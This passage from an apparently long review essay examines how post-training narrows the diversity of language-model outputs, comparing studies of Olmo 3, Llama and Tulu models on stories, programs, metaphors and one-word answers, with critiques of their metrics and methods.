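A loss of variety is harmless, or even welcome, if only wrong answers disappear. A program can check the answers to six of the tasks, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure diversity on those tasks twice, first among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. They call the drop among correct answers, as a share of the total drop, genuine narrowing.

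```
share of real narrowing = (base, correct − tuned, correct) / (base, all − tuned, all)
```

They report that real narrowing accounted for 83.4% of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions about format. The share was 57 to 64% on mathematics and 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming problems). It was under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test, where the base model's wrong programs varied far more than its few correct ones.

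The averages in the study's appendix imply higher shares for the first two tasks. The table shows embedding distances for the base and final Think models.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct | Think, all answers | Think, correct | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 95% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 65% |

For the final Instruct model, the same calculation gives 91% and 62%. Karouzos and colleagues report different figures and do not explain the difference, which may come from another way of averaging. By either set of figures, real narrowing accounts for most of the loss on IFEval and a smaller share on MBPP.

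The comparison also covers different prompts for different models. A prompt counts for a model only if that model got at least two of its 16 answers right, and on MBPP the base model was right 19% of the time and Think 44%. The base model's figure comes from the problems it could solve, which were presumably the easier ones. If easy problems have fewer different solutions, the true narrowing is larger than measured.

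Nobody can do this calculation for stories, because no program can mark a story as correct. The judge's verdicts don't help, since they show only which of two stories is better, not whether either is good enough to count. IFEval's high share is only weak evidence that most of the loss in stories is real too, even though IFEval is the closest of the six tasks to ordinary writing. An answer passes IFEval if it follows the format instructions, even if it is dull or rambling. The real narrowing there may therefore include the loss of bad writing, which would need to be separated out for stories.

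### Stories without written reasoning

The Think models' reasoning might itself make their answers more alike, for example if every story started from the same plan. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section into each reply, so that the model went straight to the answer.

Removing Think's written reasoning raised the embedding distance between its stories from 0.199 to 0.245. This recovered about an eighth of what Think had lost relative to the base model, so its stories were still much more alike than the base model's. Its win rate against the base model dropped from 97% to 93%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may impose a template on the story.

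They also state that removing the reasoning never restored diversity. That claim is too strong, even setting the stories aside, because removing the reasoning considerably increased the distance between the final Think model's answers on all three summarisation tasks.

| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | Wins against reference summaries (%), with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
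| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38, 13 |
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98, 50 |
| News articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96, 74 |

The summaries also became much worse, so much of the recovered variety may consist of errors. On the other eleven tasks, the average distance barely changed: it was 0.110 with reasoning and 0.107 without. This supports the main conclusion that most of the loss is in the weights and doesn't depend on whether the model reasons first. However, the test is slightly artificial because the models weren't trained to answer with an empty reasoning section. It also leaves out the chat template, which reduced diversity in the stories that Peeperkorn and colleagues studied.

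### Where the loss occurred

The table shows the embedding distance lost or regained at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance. The figures for all tasks are averages.

| Line | Tasks | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | All | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Think | Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 |
| Instruct | All | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Instruct | Stories | −49 | −9 | −4 |

Earlier story experiments found the largest loss at DPO. Here, measured from the base model, SFT caused most of the loss in stories in both lines. That comparison is misleading for Instruct, because its SFT began from the Think SFT checkpoint. This second round of SFT made stories more varied, raising the distance from 0.240 to 0.276. DPO then lowered it to 0.225 and RLVR to 0.202.

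Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss in the Think line to SFT data written by only two models, and the partial recovery in the Instruct line to SFT data from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, and it would mean that the effect of SFT on variety depends on the data. But the two SFT stages also start from different models, and their data differ in more than the number of sources. Training the base model directly on the Instruct data would separate some of these factors.

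### Temperature and a single family

Every model ran at a temperature of 0.6, which made the base model's stories only somewhat less varied. At the base model's recommended settings, with a temperature of 1.0 but a stricter cutoff for improbable tokens, the stories' embedding distance rose from 0.54 to 0.59 and their Vendi Score from 6.9 to 7.9. Their EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.36, so the low temperature accounts for about a fifth of the lexical gap between the base and final Think models.

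They did not run the tuned models at a higher temperature, which might have restored some variety. A large recovery in plot variety seems unlikely, because Thennal D K and Hatzel found that raising the temperature to 1.0 hardly changed how often the later Olmo 3 7B checkpoints repeated their own plots.

All 13 models share one base model and one size, so the study can't show whether the loss would be as large in other model families or at other sizes. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found a substantial loss of semantic diversity in stories when it compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The stories all began "Once upon a time". That experiment didn't test the finding about SFT data, which still depends on the two connected lines of Olmo 3.

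## The same comparison when only good outputs count

Some of the variety that Olmo 3 lost in post-training consisted of wrong answers. Shypula and colleagues had earlier argued that variety should count only among outputs good enough to use. Someone who asks for ten story premises and gets ten incoherent ones has nothing to choose from, however much they differ. When they compared models by that standard, tuned models were on average more diverse than their base models, although the same tuned models scored lower on ordinary measures of diversity.

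### Programs with no set purpose

The comparison covers 19 models: the Llama 2 base models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion, and versions of each after SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning (RL). Shypula and colleagues classify each model by the last major method in its training, so the Tulu 3 models classified as RL had also been through SFT and DPO.

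Half of the study uses programs, because a computer can check them without a human or a language model as judge. Shypula and colleagues took 108 programming competition problems and removed the question, leaving only a description of the input. In one task, the model gets a description of up to 30 sets of four real numbers and has to write a function that processes them. It could average the numbers, sort them or do anything else. Each model wrote 32 programs per task under each of three prompts, which contained no examples, two examples, or two examples with written reasoning.

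A program counts as working if it returns something for every test input without an error. Two programs count as the same if they return identical results on all the test inputs. The score is then

```
effective semantic diversity = number of different working programs / 32
```

The standard for a working program is low, since a function that returns its input unchanged would pass. Two programs can also count as different for a minor reason, because the stored results include the type of each value and so treat 5 and 5.0 as different outputs. Shypula and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment that accepted only programs that return a list of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers, and the results were similar.

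The changes below are effect sizes (Cohen's d), which divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is across models and prompts, so a small but consistent change can have a large effect size. From base to tuned models, effective semantic diversity rose (1.34) and embedding distance fell (−1.53). From SFT to RL, effective semantic diversity also rose (2.49) and embedding distance also fell (−2.29).

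When Shypula and colleagues compared only the working programs, the RL models repeated themselves more than the SFT models, with an effect size of −3.12. This is compatible with the rise in the overall score. Suppose that 16 of an SFT model's 32 programs work and 15 of those are distinct, while 26 of an RL model's 32 programs work and 20 are distinct. The RL model has more distinct working programs, but its working programs are more likely to be repeats.

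For that analysis, they switched from counting different programs to averaging over pairs, because the share of different programs tends to fall as a sample grows. The pairwise rule in the main text has a flaw. It gives 0 to a pair of broken programs and to a pair of identical working ones, and 1 to every other pair, including a broken program paired with a working one. Take ten programs, of which five are broken and five are identical:

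```
broken with broken      10 pairs × 0
working with working    10 pairs × 0
broken with working     25 pairs × 1
score = 25 / 45 = 0.56
```

The set contains one usable idea, and the set would score 0 if all ten programs worked. The appendix gives a different version of the rule, in which any pair with a broken program scores 0. The flaw probably didn't affect the results, because Shypula and colleagues used the simple count for most of the program experiments and needed the pairwise rule only for sets without broken programs.

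### A formula for stories

Stories don't simply work or fail, so the study uses a graded score for the other half, 100 prompts from the Reddit dataset. GPT-4.1 mini, which also judged the Olmo 3 stories, rated the quality of each story and the similarity between pairs of stories. The score for a pair is

```
score = quality(story 1) × quality(story 2) × (1 − similarity)
```

Suppose a base model's stories all have a quality of 0.3 and a distance (1 − similarity) of 0.9, while a tuned model's have a quality of 0.9 and a distance of 0.3.

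```
base:    0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081
tuned:   0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243
```

The tuned model scores three times as high, although its stories are only a third as far apart. In general, the tuned model scores higher when

```
distance(tuned) / distance(base)  >  ( quality(base) / quality(tuned) )²
```

With three times the base model's quality, the tuned model's distance only has to exceed a ninth of the base model's, or 0.1 in this example.

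One reasonable argument for multiplying by quality twice is that two stories give a reader a choice only if both are worth reading. If quality is the chance that a reader could use a story, its square is the chance that both stories in a random pair are usable.

### Less distance, but more after weighting

The table gives the effect sizes for stories. Unweighted distance is the judge's dissimilarity score before any adjustment for quality.

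| Change | Quality | Unweighted distance | Quality-weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to all tuned models | +2.02 | −3.60 | +1.50 |
| Base to SFT | +2.19 | −2.61 | +1.66 |
| Base to DPO | +1.51 | −4.27 | +0.89 |
| Base to RL | +4.88 | −5.68 | +3.91 |
| SFT to RL | +5.79 | −4.67 | +2.76 |

All of these changes are statistically significant. In the first row, the tuned models' stories were much more alike but also better, and the gain in quality outweighed the loss of distance in the combined score. The last row covers only Tulu 3, because Shypula and colleagues did not pair Tulu's SFT models with Meta's RL models. That leaves three RL models under three prompts, or nine comparisons.

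Larger models showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Their stories were slightly more alike than those of smaller models in the same family (−0.20), but had a higher weighted score (+0.53). NoveltyBench had also found that larger models mostly gave fewer distinct answers.

The appendix lists average scores for every model in the natural-language experiments. These are the scores, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B and the models made from it, with no examples in the prompt.

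| Model | Quality | Unweighted distance | Quality-weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tulu 3, SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tulu 3, RL | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

For Tulu 3, SFT doubled the weighted score. DPO and RL then raised quality a lot but also reduced distance a lot, so the score stayed roughly the same.

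### Scores that don't match the effect sizes

The full list in the appendix has 45 comparisons of a tuned model with its base. The tuned model's unweighted distance is lower in all 45, and its weighted score is higher in 32. Recalculating the overall effect size from the list gives about 0.85, compared with the reported 1.50.

The difference is more serious for the step from SFT to RL, where the reported effect is a large gain of 2.76. In the list, however, the RL model's weighted score is higher in only four of the nine comparisons, and its average is slightly lower. Shypula and colleagues do not explain this. The list may cover other writing tasks as well as the 100 story prompts.

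They also ran smaller tests with ten prompts each for stories, argumentative essays and brainstorming. The weighted score again rose from base to tuned models, with effects of 0.80, 0.86 and 1.05. From SFT to RL, it rose significantly only for brainstorming. The evidence that post-training as a whole raises the weighted score is therefore much stronger than the evidence that preference tuning adds anything after SFT.

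The result also depends heavily on who did the tuning. In the list, Tulu models have a higher weighted score than their base models in 30 of 33 comparisons. Meta's own Llama 2 chat and Llama 3.1 Instruct models have a lower weighted score than their base models in 10 of 12, including all six for Llama 3.1, mainly because the judge rated their stories as poor. It gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a quality of 37%, barely above the base model, and gave Tulu 3, which was tuned from the same base, 91%.

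Meta's models may write better stories than these scores suggest. The 70-billion-parameter Instruct model's quality fell from 69% to 36% when the prompt included two examples, which suggests that the prompts suited it poorly. *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026) reports a similar reversal. When base and tuned models received the same plain-text prompts, the tuned version of Qwen 2.5 produced worse translations and summaries than its base, probably because the prompts lacked its chat template. A score that multiplies by quality twice also magnifies the effect of any such mismatch.

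### How much depends on squaring quality

Counting quality once instead of twice would change the result. In the earlier example, both models would score 0.27. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough version of the same check:

```
                quality × distance     quality² × distance
base            0.322 × 0.697 = 0.22           0.07
Tulu 3, SFT     0.586 × 0.602 = 0.35           0.21
Tulu 3, RL      0.907 × 0.248 = 0.23           0.20
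```

The last column differs from the reported scores because multiplying averages is not the same as averaging products. When quality is counted once, SFT still raises the score, but the final model scores about the same as the base model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the final Tulu model would score 0.19 and the base model 0.34.

The comparison also depends on the quality of the base model. Without examples in the prompt, the judge gave Llama 2 7B a quality of 20% and Llama 3.1 70B 56%. Because quality can't exceed 100%, tuning can multiply the first figure by four or more but can't double the second. On the same prompt, the 70-billion-parameter base model had a slightly higher weighted score than the final Tulu model, at 18.0 against 16.0. If base models continue to improve, the advantage of tuned models on this measure could shrink or disappear.

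Sumita and colleagues plot quality and diversity on separate axes, so they don't have to choose a weight. One model clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. Neither model in the example would clearly beat the other, since one has better stories and the other more varied ones. To compare methods that trade quality against diversity, Sumita and colleagues measure the area that each method's results cover on the chart. Their own method joins the lower layers of a tuned model to the upper layers of its base, and varying the point where they join gives a range of compromises. In most settings, this range covered a larger area than changing the temperature did.

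They apply this only to translation and summarisation. They do not score the quality of stories, because a prompt has many good stories and similarity to one reference story is a poor measure of quality. Shypula and colleagues avoid this problem by using a language-model judge, but the judge introduces other problems.

### One judge for quality and similarity

GPT-4.1 mini supplies every term in the formula for stories, so its biases can affect both the unweighted and weighted results. As with the Olmo 3 stories, it may favour the prose of tuned models, which would raise their weighted scores. It could also rate two incoherent stories as dissimilar because it can't identify a plot in either, which would raise the base model's unweighted distance. These biases would widen the gap between the two results.

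The quality rubric for creative writing has six criteria, including readability, relevance and plot logic. Another is originality, which includes avoiding clichés. But the judge rates the quality of each story separately, so only the similarity score would reflect repetition across stories.

Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are harder to interpret than the result of running a program, and that a model could learn to exploit the judge. The program experiment supports the story result because it shows the same reversal without a judge. However, a working program meets only a minimum standard, and a base model that often fails to meet it is at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with how many different ideas it can produce.

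Lexical diversity in stories rose from base to tuned models with an effect size of 1.65, but for Llama 3.1 8B prompted without examples, the score rose only from 96.4 to 99.1 out of 100. Almost every four-word sequence in the base model's stories was already different, so the large effect size doesn't mean that readers would see much richer wording. In programs, lexical diversity fell from SFT to RL. The workshop version by Shypula and colleagues makes a more modest claim than the full paper, that preference tuning reduces variety in the syntax of programs but preserves variety in what they do.

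### Several answers gathered into one

A tuned model's answers may also look alike because each one covers more points. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this explanation in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. Suppose a base model gives five answers to a question about managing time. Three offer one suggestion each: make a to-do list, start earlier or silence the phone. The fourth is irrelevant, and the fifth is a block of computer code. If the tuned model gives all three suggestions every time, its answers hardly vary, but the reader loses nothing useful.

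They call a range of views across repeated answers distributional pluralism, and a range within a single answer Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. They hypothesized that tuning reduces distributional pluralism and increases Overton pluralism.

To test it, they compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 controversial questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. They sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 0.5.

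| Measure | Controversial, base | Controversial, chat | Open-ended, base | Open-ended, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between answers | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 2.21 | 4.78 | 3.08 | 4.94 |
| Average length | 37 | 412 | 149 | 552 |

The chat model's answers had more words in common, as in other experiments, but they were also far longer. Lake and colleagues gave GPT-4 a base answer and a chat answer to the same question and had it rate how fully the chat answer covered the information in the base answer, from 1 (the base answer was completely new) to 5 (it was redundant). GPT-4 also rated each base answer's helpfulness. On the open-ended questions, the chat answer tended to cover the helpful base answers, and the ones it missed tended to be unhelpful.

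For the controversial questions, GPT-4 classified each answer as yes, no, both or other. Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model presented both sides far more often, and more consistently across the five samples. This could help explain why Olmo 3's answers about contested topics became so similar, since answers that all present both sides will have similar embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues did not check whether Olmo 3's answers did this.

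The coverage test favours longer answers, because an answer 11 times as long as another has more room to include everything the shorter one says. GPT-4 may also rate answers as less helpful because they are short. Five samples at a low temperature could easily miss useful but rare answers from the base model. An answer that presents both sides also doesn't fully replace two answers that each argue for one, because a committed argument may be more detailed or more persuasive.

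In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues tested whether the base model could write the chat model's answers. They gave it similar questions with the chat model's answers, plus a short summary of the answer they wanted. On the open-ended questions, the best of five attempts overlapped with the chat answer almost as much as two chat answers did with each other (0.33 against 0.34). The summary made the task much easier, but the result fits their view that tuning selects from what a base model can already write.

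Lake and colleagues limit their conclusions to two sets of English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The explanation also can't apply to much creative work. A story can't include five alternative plots the way an answer about time management can include five suggestions, so a model that tells the same story every time leaves the other plots out. Similarly, a request to name a horse calls for only one name.

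Later work, such as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), uses Overton pluralism as a training goal. That doesn't establish that ordinary tuning already achieves it.

### How many outputs a person can read

The number of different good outputs depends on how many outputs are good and how often the good ones repeat each other. In the program experiment, RL increased both. The weighted score combines these two factors, but unweighted distance doesn't measure how many outputs are good, so the two measures can move in opposite directions and both be correct.

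Whether the share of good outputs or the variety among them matters more depends on how many outputs someone is willing to read. Suppose a fifth of a base model's stories are good and the good ones are all different, while nine tenths of a tuned model's stories are good but they share five equally common plots.

| Stories generated | Different good stories, base | Different good stories, tuned |
|---|---|---|
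| 10 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 25 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 5.0 |

The tuned model is better for someone who reads ten stories, but the base model is much better for an editor who can sort through a hundred. Averaging over pairs of stories would not reveal this, because the average stays about the same however many stories the model writes. Shypula and colleagues always used 32 outputs and suggest testing whether some kinds of model stop producing new programs sooner than others.

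When a thousand people each take one story, the important measure is how much the good stories differ. Shypula and colleagues limited their comparison to good outputs only for programs. They could do the same for stories by keeping those their judge scored above a set threshold and measuring the distance between them. That would show directly whether a base model's good stories are more varied than a tuned model's.

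## Base models that also converge when prompted like assistants

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that a base model has already learned from its training text to favour certain answers, and that tuning reveals and strengthens these preferences but does not create them. Most of the experiments so far instead treat the base model as the varied one and measure how much of its variety tuning removed.

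### Similarity after each stage

Fortier and colleagues put 100 Infinity-Chat questions to two sizes of Tulu 3 and two of Olmo 3. Each checkpoint answered every question 50 times. The table gives the average cosine similarity between answers to the same question, so a higher figure means less variety.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
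| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

After SFT, the answers to most questions had a similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised it only modestly. The questions with the most uniform answers also stayed largely the same from one stage to the next, with rank correlations of 0.870 to 0.994. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers converged before preference tuning began.

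That conclusion fits Olmo 3 better than Tulu 3. Using the same embedding model, Schaeffer and colleagues measured 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas. Tulu's averages after SFT are at or just above that range, so they are weak evidence that its answers shared ideas. DPO then added 0.09 to 0.10, which is not a small increase on this scale.

The rank correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the ranking of questions could be stable even if tuning causes much of the convergence. This would happen if similarity depends mostly on the question. A request for a sentence ending in "apple", for example, leaves room for little except short, similar answers at any stage of training.

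This measurement leaves out the base models, because they need special prompts to answer questions. It therefore can't show whether the answers converged during SFT or were already similar before it. Fortier and colleagues ran two more sets of experiments to find out.

### Teaching a base model the form of a metaphor

For the first set, Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instructions with answers, plus 30 requests for metaphors, each answered in the form "[topic] is a [image]". The 30 examples avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any image that might suggest an answer for them. They then sampled 100 metaphors per test topic from the trained model.

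Certain images still recurred. Time was most often compared to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map, while metaphors for hope were more mixed. On average, the most common image for a topic made up 39% of its metaphors. Training on a different sentence form ("Like [image], [topic] is") produced similar images, but the preference for them was weaker. The training examples contained none of these metaphors, so the preferences probably came from the base model.

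In the next step, Fortier and colleagues added a single metaphor for each test topic and repeated the training. The result depended on how common the added image already was:

- If it was the topic's favourite, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors.
- If it was the sixth most common image, it appeared in 1% to 12%.
- If it was an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, it never appeared.

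The researchers then varied how many copies of the time metaphor the training data contained. One copy was enough to strengthen the river metaphor, but the model needed five to seven copies to learn the sandwich metaphor.

Fortier and colleagues say these results show that tuning data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. The repeated sandwich contradicts that as a general rule. Five to seven copies are only about 0.5% to 0.7% of the training examples, although the model went through the whole set 14 times. The experiment shows that an unlikely image needs more training than a likely one.

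With enough one-sided data, tuning can reverse a model's preference, not only strengthen it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on everyday decisions that pit one cultural value against another, such as individualism against collectivism, with every example favouring the same side. After SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all new questions, even when the starting model had preferred the other. These were choices between two given answers, which are easier to change than the images a model uses when it writes its own metaphor.

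The food examples also reduced the share of the original favourites, which bears on whether more varied tuning data would help. In the main experiments, which trained only a small set of added weights, the average share fell from 39% to 32%. In a check that trained all of the model's weights, it fell more, from about 43% to 26%. For nostalgia, the photograph fell from 79% to 32% in that check, although no metaphor used the cupcake from the added example. Another conventional image may have taken over some of the lost share, so the metaphors did not necessarily become more varied. Still, the drop weakens the suggestion by Fortier and colleagues that diversifying the tuning data might not be a direct solution.

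### Four words before the metaphor

The second set of experiments involves no training. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B) the start of a sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". In another condition, they added an assistant-like opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", before it. They sampled 100 completions for each topic and model.

Plain completion gave a wide range of images for time, from a rubber band to a worm. One completion called nostalgia "a form of schizophrenia". With the four extra words, the metaphors became much more conventional. The table shows the most common image and its share.

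| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Llama's 87% for the river as an image of time falls between the shares that Schaeffer and colleagues found in newer and older tuned models. But time is an extreme case, since the most common image averaged 34% on the other four topics.

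The contrast with plain completion may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the program used to find the image in each metaphor could have missed some repeated images in the plain completions. It located the image by its position in the sentence, and plain completions often didn't follow the expected form. For example, "The smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen" has no single word that the program could reliably pick out.

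For Llama, the assistant prompt and tuning agree on the river and the shadow but produce different favourites for the other three topics. The base model given the assistant prompt calls language a bridge and nostalgia a time machine, while the model trained on the metaphor format calls language a map and nostalgia a photograph. So tuning does not seem to simply reveal what the assistant prompt brings out. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model has several sets of preferences, and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones.

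### Any specific prompt narrows the answers

A base model has learned from many kinds of writing, and a plain opening leaves open which kind comes next. "Sure! Happy to help." makes some kinds much more likely than others. Suppose that assistant-like text compares time to a river 87% of the time and all other text does so 10% of the time. If a plain opening leads to assistant-like text in 10% of cases, and tuning raises that to 99%, the overall share of rivers changes as follows:

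```
before tuning:   0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18
after tuning:    0.99 × 0.87 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.86
```

In this example, the base model already prefers rivers in assistant-like text, and tuning reveals that preference without changing it. Tuning also raises the overall share of rivers from 18% to 86%, because it moves nearly all the answers into that kind of text. A base model that gives a narrow range of answers to one prompt may still give varied answers overall.

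Fortier and colleagues' own tests with example metaphors support this view. When the prompt began with three common metaphors (a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm), 82% of the base model's metaphors for time were rivers and 17% were thieves. With three less conventional ones (a library, a garden and a kettle), rivers fell to 27% and thieves to 2%, and the remaining 71% covered 26 other images. Examples about nature also produced more images from nature. The base model therefore converged much more when the prompt suggested conventional writing than when it suggested something fresher. A further control could test whether sounding like an assistant has any special effect by using other short openings, such as the start of a school exercise or a magazine column.

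Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, tested many more openings, mostly on random-number tasks. They gave Olmo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and their base models 15 tasks, such as picking a digit, and began each answer with one of 100 openings, from "Drumroll..." to "According to my calculations, the number is". The numbers the base models picked most often depended heavily on the opening. After SFT, nearly all the openings led to the same mix of numbers, which closely resembled the mix the base model had produced after one particular opening.

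This supports the claim that SFT selects an existing pattern, but it also shows that SFT removes the others. The evidence for selection is weaker because Samanta and colleagues chose the closest match out of 100 openings after seeing the tuned model's answers, which makes a good match easier to find. For one-word metaphors about time, none of the 100 openings revealed a pattern that SFT could have selected. West is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.

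### Chat templates in tuned models

Yun and colleagues also tested the chat template's effect on the same five tuned models in eight tasks besides Reddit stories, including open requests for news, travel suggestions and books. Across all nine tasks, the answers were less varied with the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The table shows the mean embedding distance for two of the tasks.

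| Tuned model | Short stories, template | Short stories, instruction alone | Explanations, template | Explanations, instruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.385 | 0.144 | 0.209 |
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT only) | 0.392 | 0.555 | 0.414 | 0.496 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.176 | 0.374 | 0.118 | 0.236 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.467 | 0.186 | 0.287 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.260 | 0.372 | 0.154 | 0.213 |

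To find out which part of the template matters, Yun and colleagues replaced its markers with meaningless ones, and then with the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both versions produced less varied answers than the instruction alone. Anything that looks like a dialogue seems to narrow the answers, even without the exact markers from training. "Sure! Happy to help." has a similar effect on a base model.

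Yun and colleagues also tuned a small Llama model twice on the same instructions and answers, once with the template and once without any markers. They then prompted each version in its own format. The version without markers gave more varied answers on eight of the nine tasks, with a distance of 0.526 against 0.425 on the Reddit story prompts. A reward model also rated its best answers to general questions higher. So models trained on the same answers can differ in variety depending on how the developer formats those answers. They did not measure the base model's variety, so their results can't show how much either version lost.

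Prompt format also can't explain the whole difference between base and tuned models, since Peeperkorn and colleagues found a gap even when both were given the same plain prompt.

### Chatbot text in the training data

Recent base models may have learned from chatbot output in their training data. In that case, a base model that converges after "Sure! Happy to help." could be imitating earlier tuned models. The convergence would then come from base training, as Fortier and colleagues argue, but the tuning of those earlier models would still be its original source.

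The developers' reports confirm that two of the three base models were trained on this kind of text. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the last part of Olmo 3's base training included instructions and answers from Tulu 3's SFT data. They separated the messages with blank lines instead of chat markers, so the base model learned to continue such exchanges as plain text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes trillions of training tokens generated by earlier Qwen models, including instructions and answers to questions. Qwen3 also needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that exposure to such text may be why. For Llama, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes only that training on other models' output can't be ruled out.

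The metaphor training has a similar problem, because Fortier and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to write the 30 examples of the format. The examples didn't contain the favourite images, but their style could have steered the base model towards chatbot-like text.

An assistant's habits may come from sources other than chatbot text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of tuned models that corresponds to the assistant character. Pushing two base models in that direction tended to make them write as helpful human characters. A prompt such as "Sure! Happy to help." may likewise lead a base model to imitate a teacher or a shop assistant, whose metaphors would also tend to be conventional.

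Models trained on little or no chatbot text offer a way to test this. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* suggests that OpenAI's base model davinci-002 was probably trained on little of it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text up to that year, apart from one known leak of later material. If these models also wrote about rivers and thieves after a polite offer of help, chatbot text could hardly be the reason.

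### Favourites in one-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that tuning reveals existing preferences, along with a counterexample. Parikh asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also simply to pick a word. The models agreed strongly, with "oak" making up 95% of the trees. Parikh then checked how base models ranked about six common answers in each category. The 105 models' most common answer already ranked first in the base models in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance.

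For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, that share was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT raised the favourite's average share of the probability among the common answers from 44% to 58%. When the model answered freely, the favourite's share rose from 23% to 54%, though part of that increase came from the model learning to answer the question at all. DPO and reinforcement learning had little effect.

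People also have favourites, but weaker ones. In an older survey of US students, 31% named an oak first. Chatbots' preference for oaks could therefore come from human writing, but that wouldn't explain why they choose oaks almost every time.

The counterexample is "serendipity", the most common answer when Parikh asked the 105 models to pick any word. The Olmo base model never gave it in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%, although it appears in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples. DPO and reinforcement learning then made it rarer. The base model's true rate could still have been up to about 1.5%, so it may have had a slight preference for the word that SFT multiplied at least ninefold. An increase that large makes it hard to distinguish between SFT revealing a preference and causing one.

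### Telling the two explanations apart

A base model gives every possible answer some probability, so researchers can always say that tuning amplified something already there. To be testable, the claim that tuning reveals existing sameness needs stricter predictions. A base model prompted as an assistant should give the same most common answers as its tuned version, at about the same rates. This should hold across many questions and neutral openings, and in models trained without any chatbot text. So far, the evidence is good for metaphors about time, mixed for the other four metaphor topics and missing for stories. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that five topics and small models may not represent other open-ended tasks.

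If tuning causes the loss, changing the tuning should change the amount of variety even when the base model stays the same. Karouzos and colleagues found different patterns of loss in two lines of models built from the same Olmo 3 base, and they attribute the difference to the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT does not inherently reduce variety, and that further fine-tuning can raise or lower variety toward a chosen target. Both results are evidence against the conclusion by Fortier and colleagues that changes after base training may not be enough.

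Someone who asks a chatbot for a metaphor gets one about a river under either explanation. Which explanation is correct matters more to developers, who have to decide which stage of training to change, and to writers who can run a base model without the assistant's opening.

Chatbot users would also notice whether a model can still give a different answer on request. After one-sided training, the models Dierking and colleagues tested became less able to argue for the other side, even when told to. Models asked for something unusual can also converge on the same few answers. When Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

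## Which findings repeat across model families, and when variety survives

The table lists thirteen experiments from earlier sections that compared a base model with a tuned one. The last column shows whether people judged the output.

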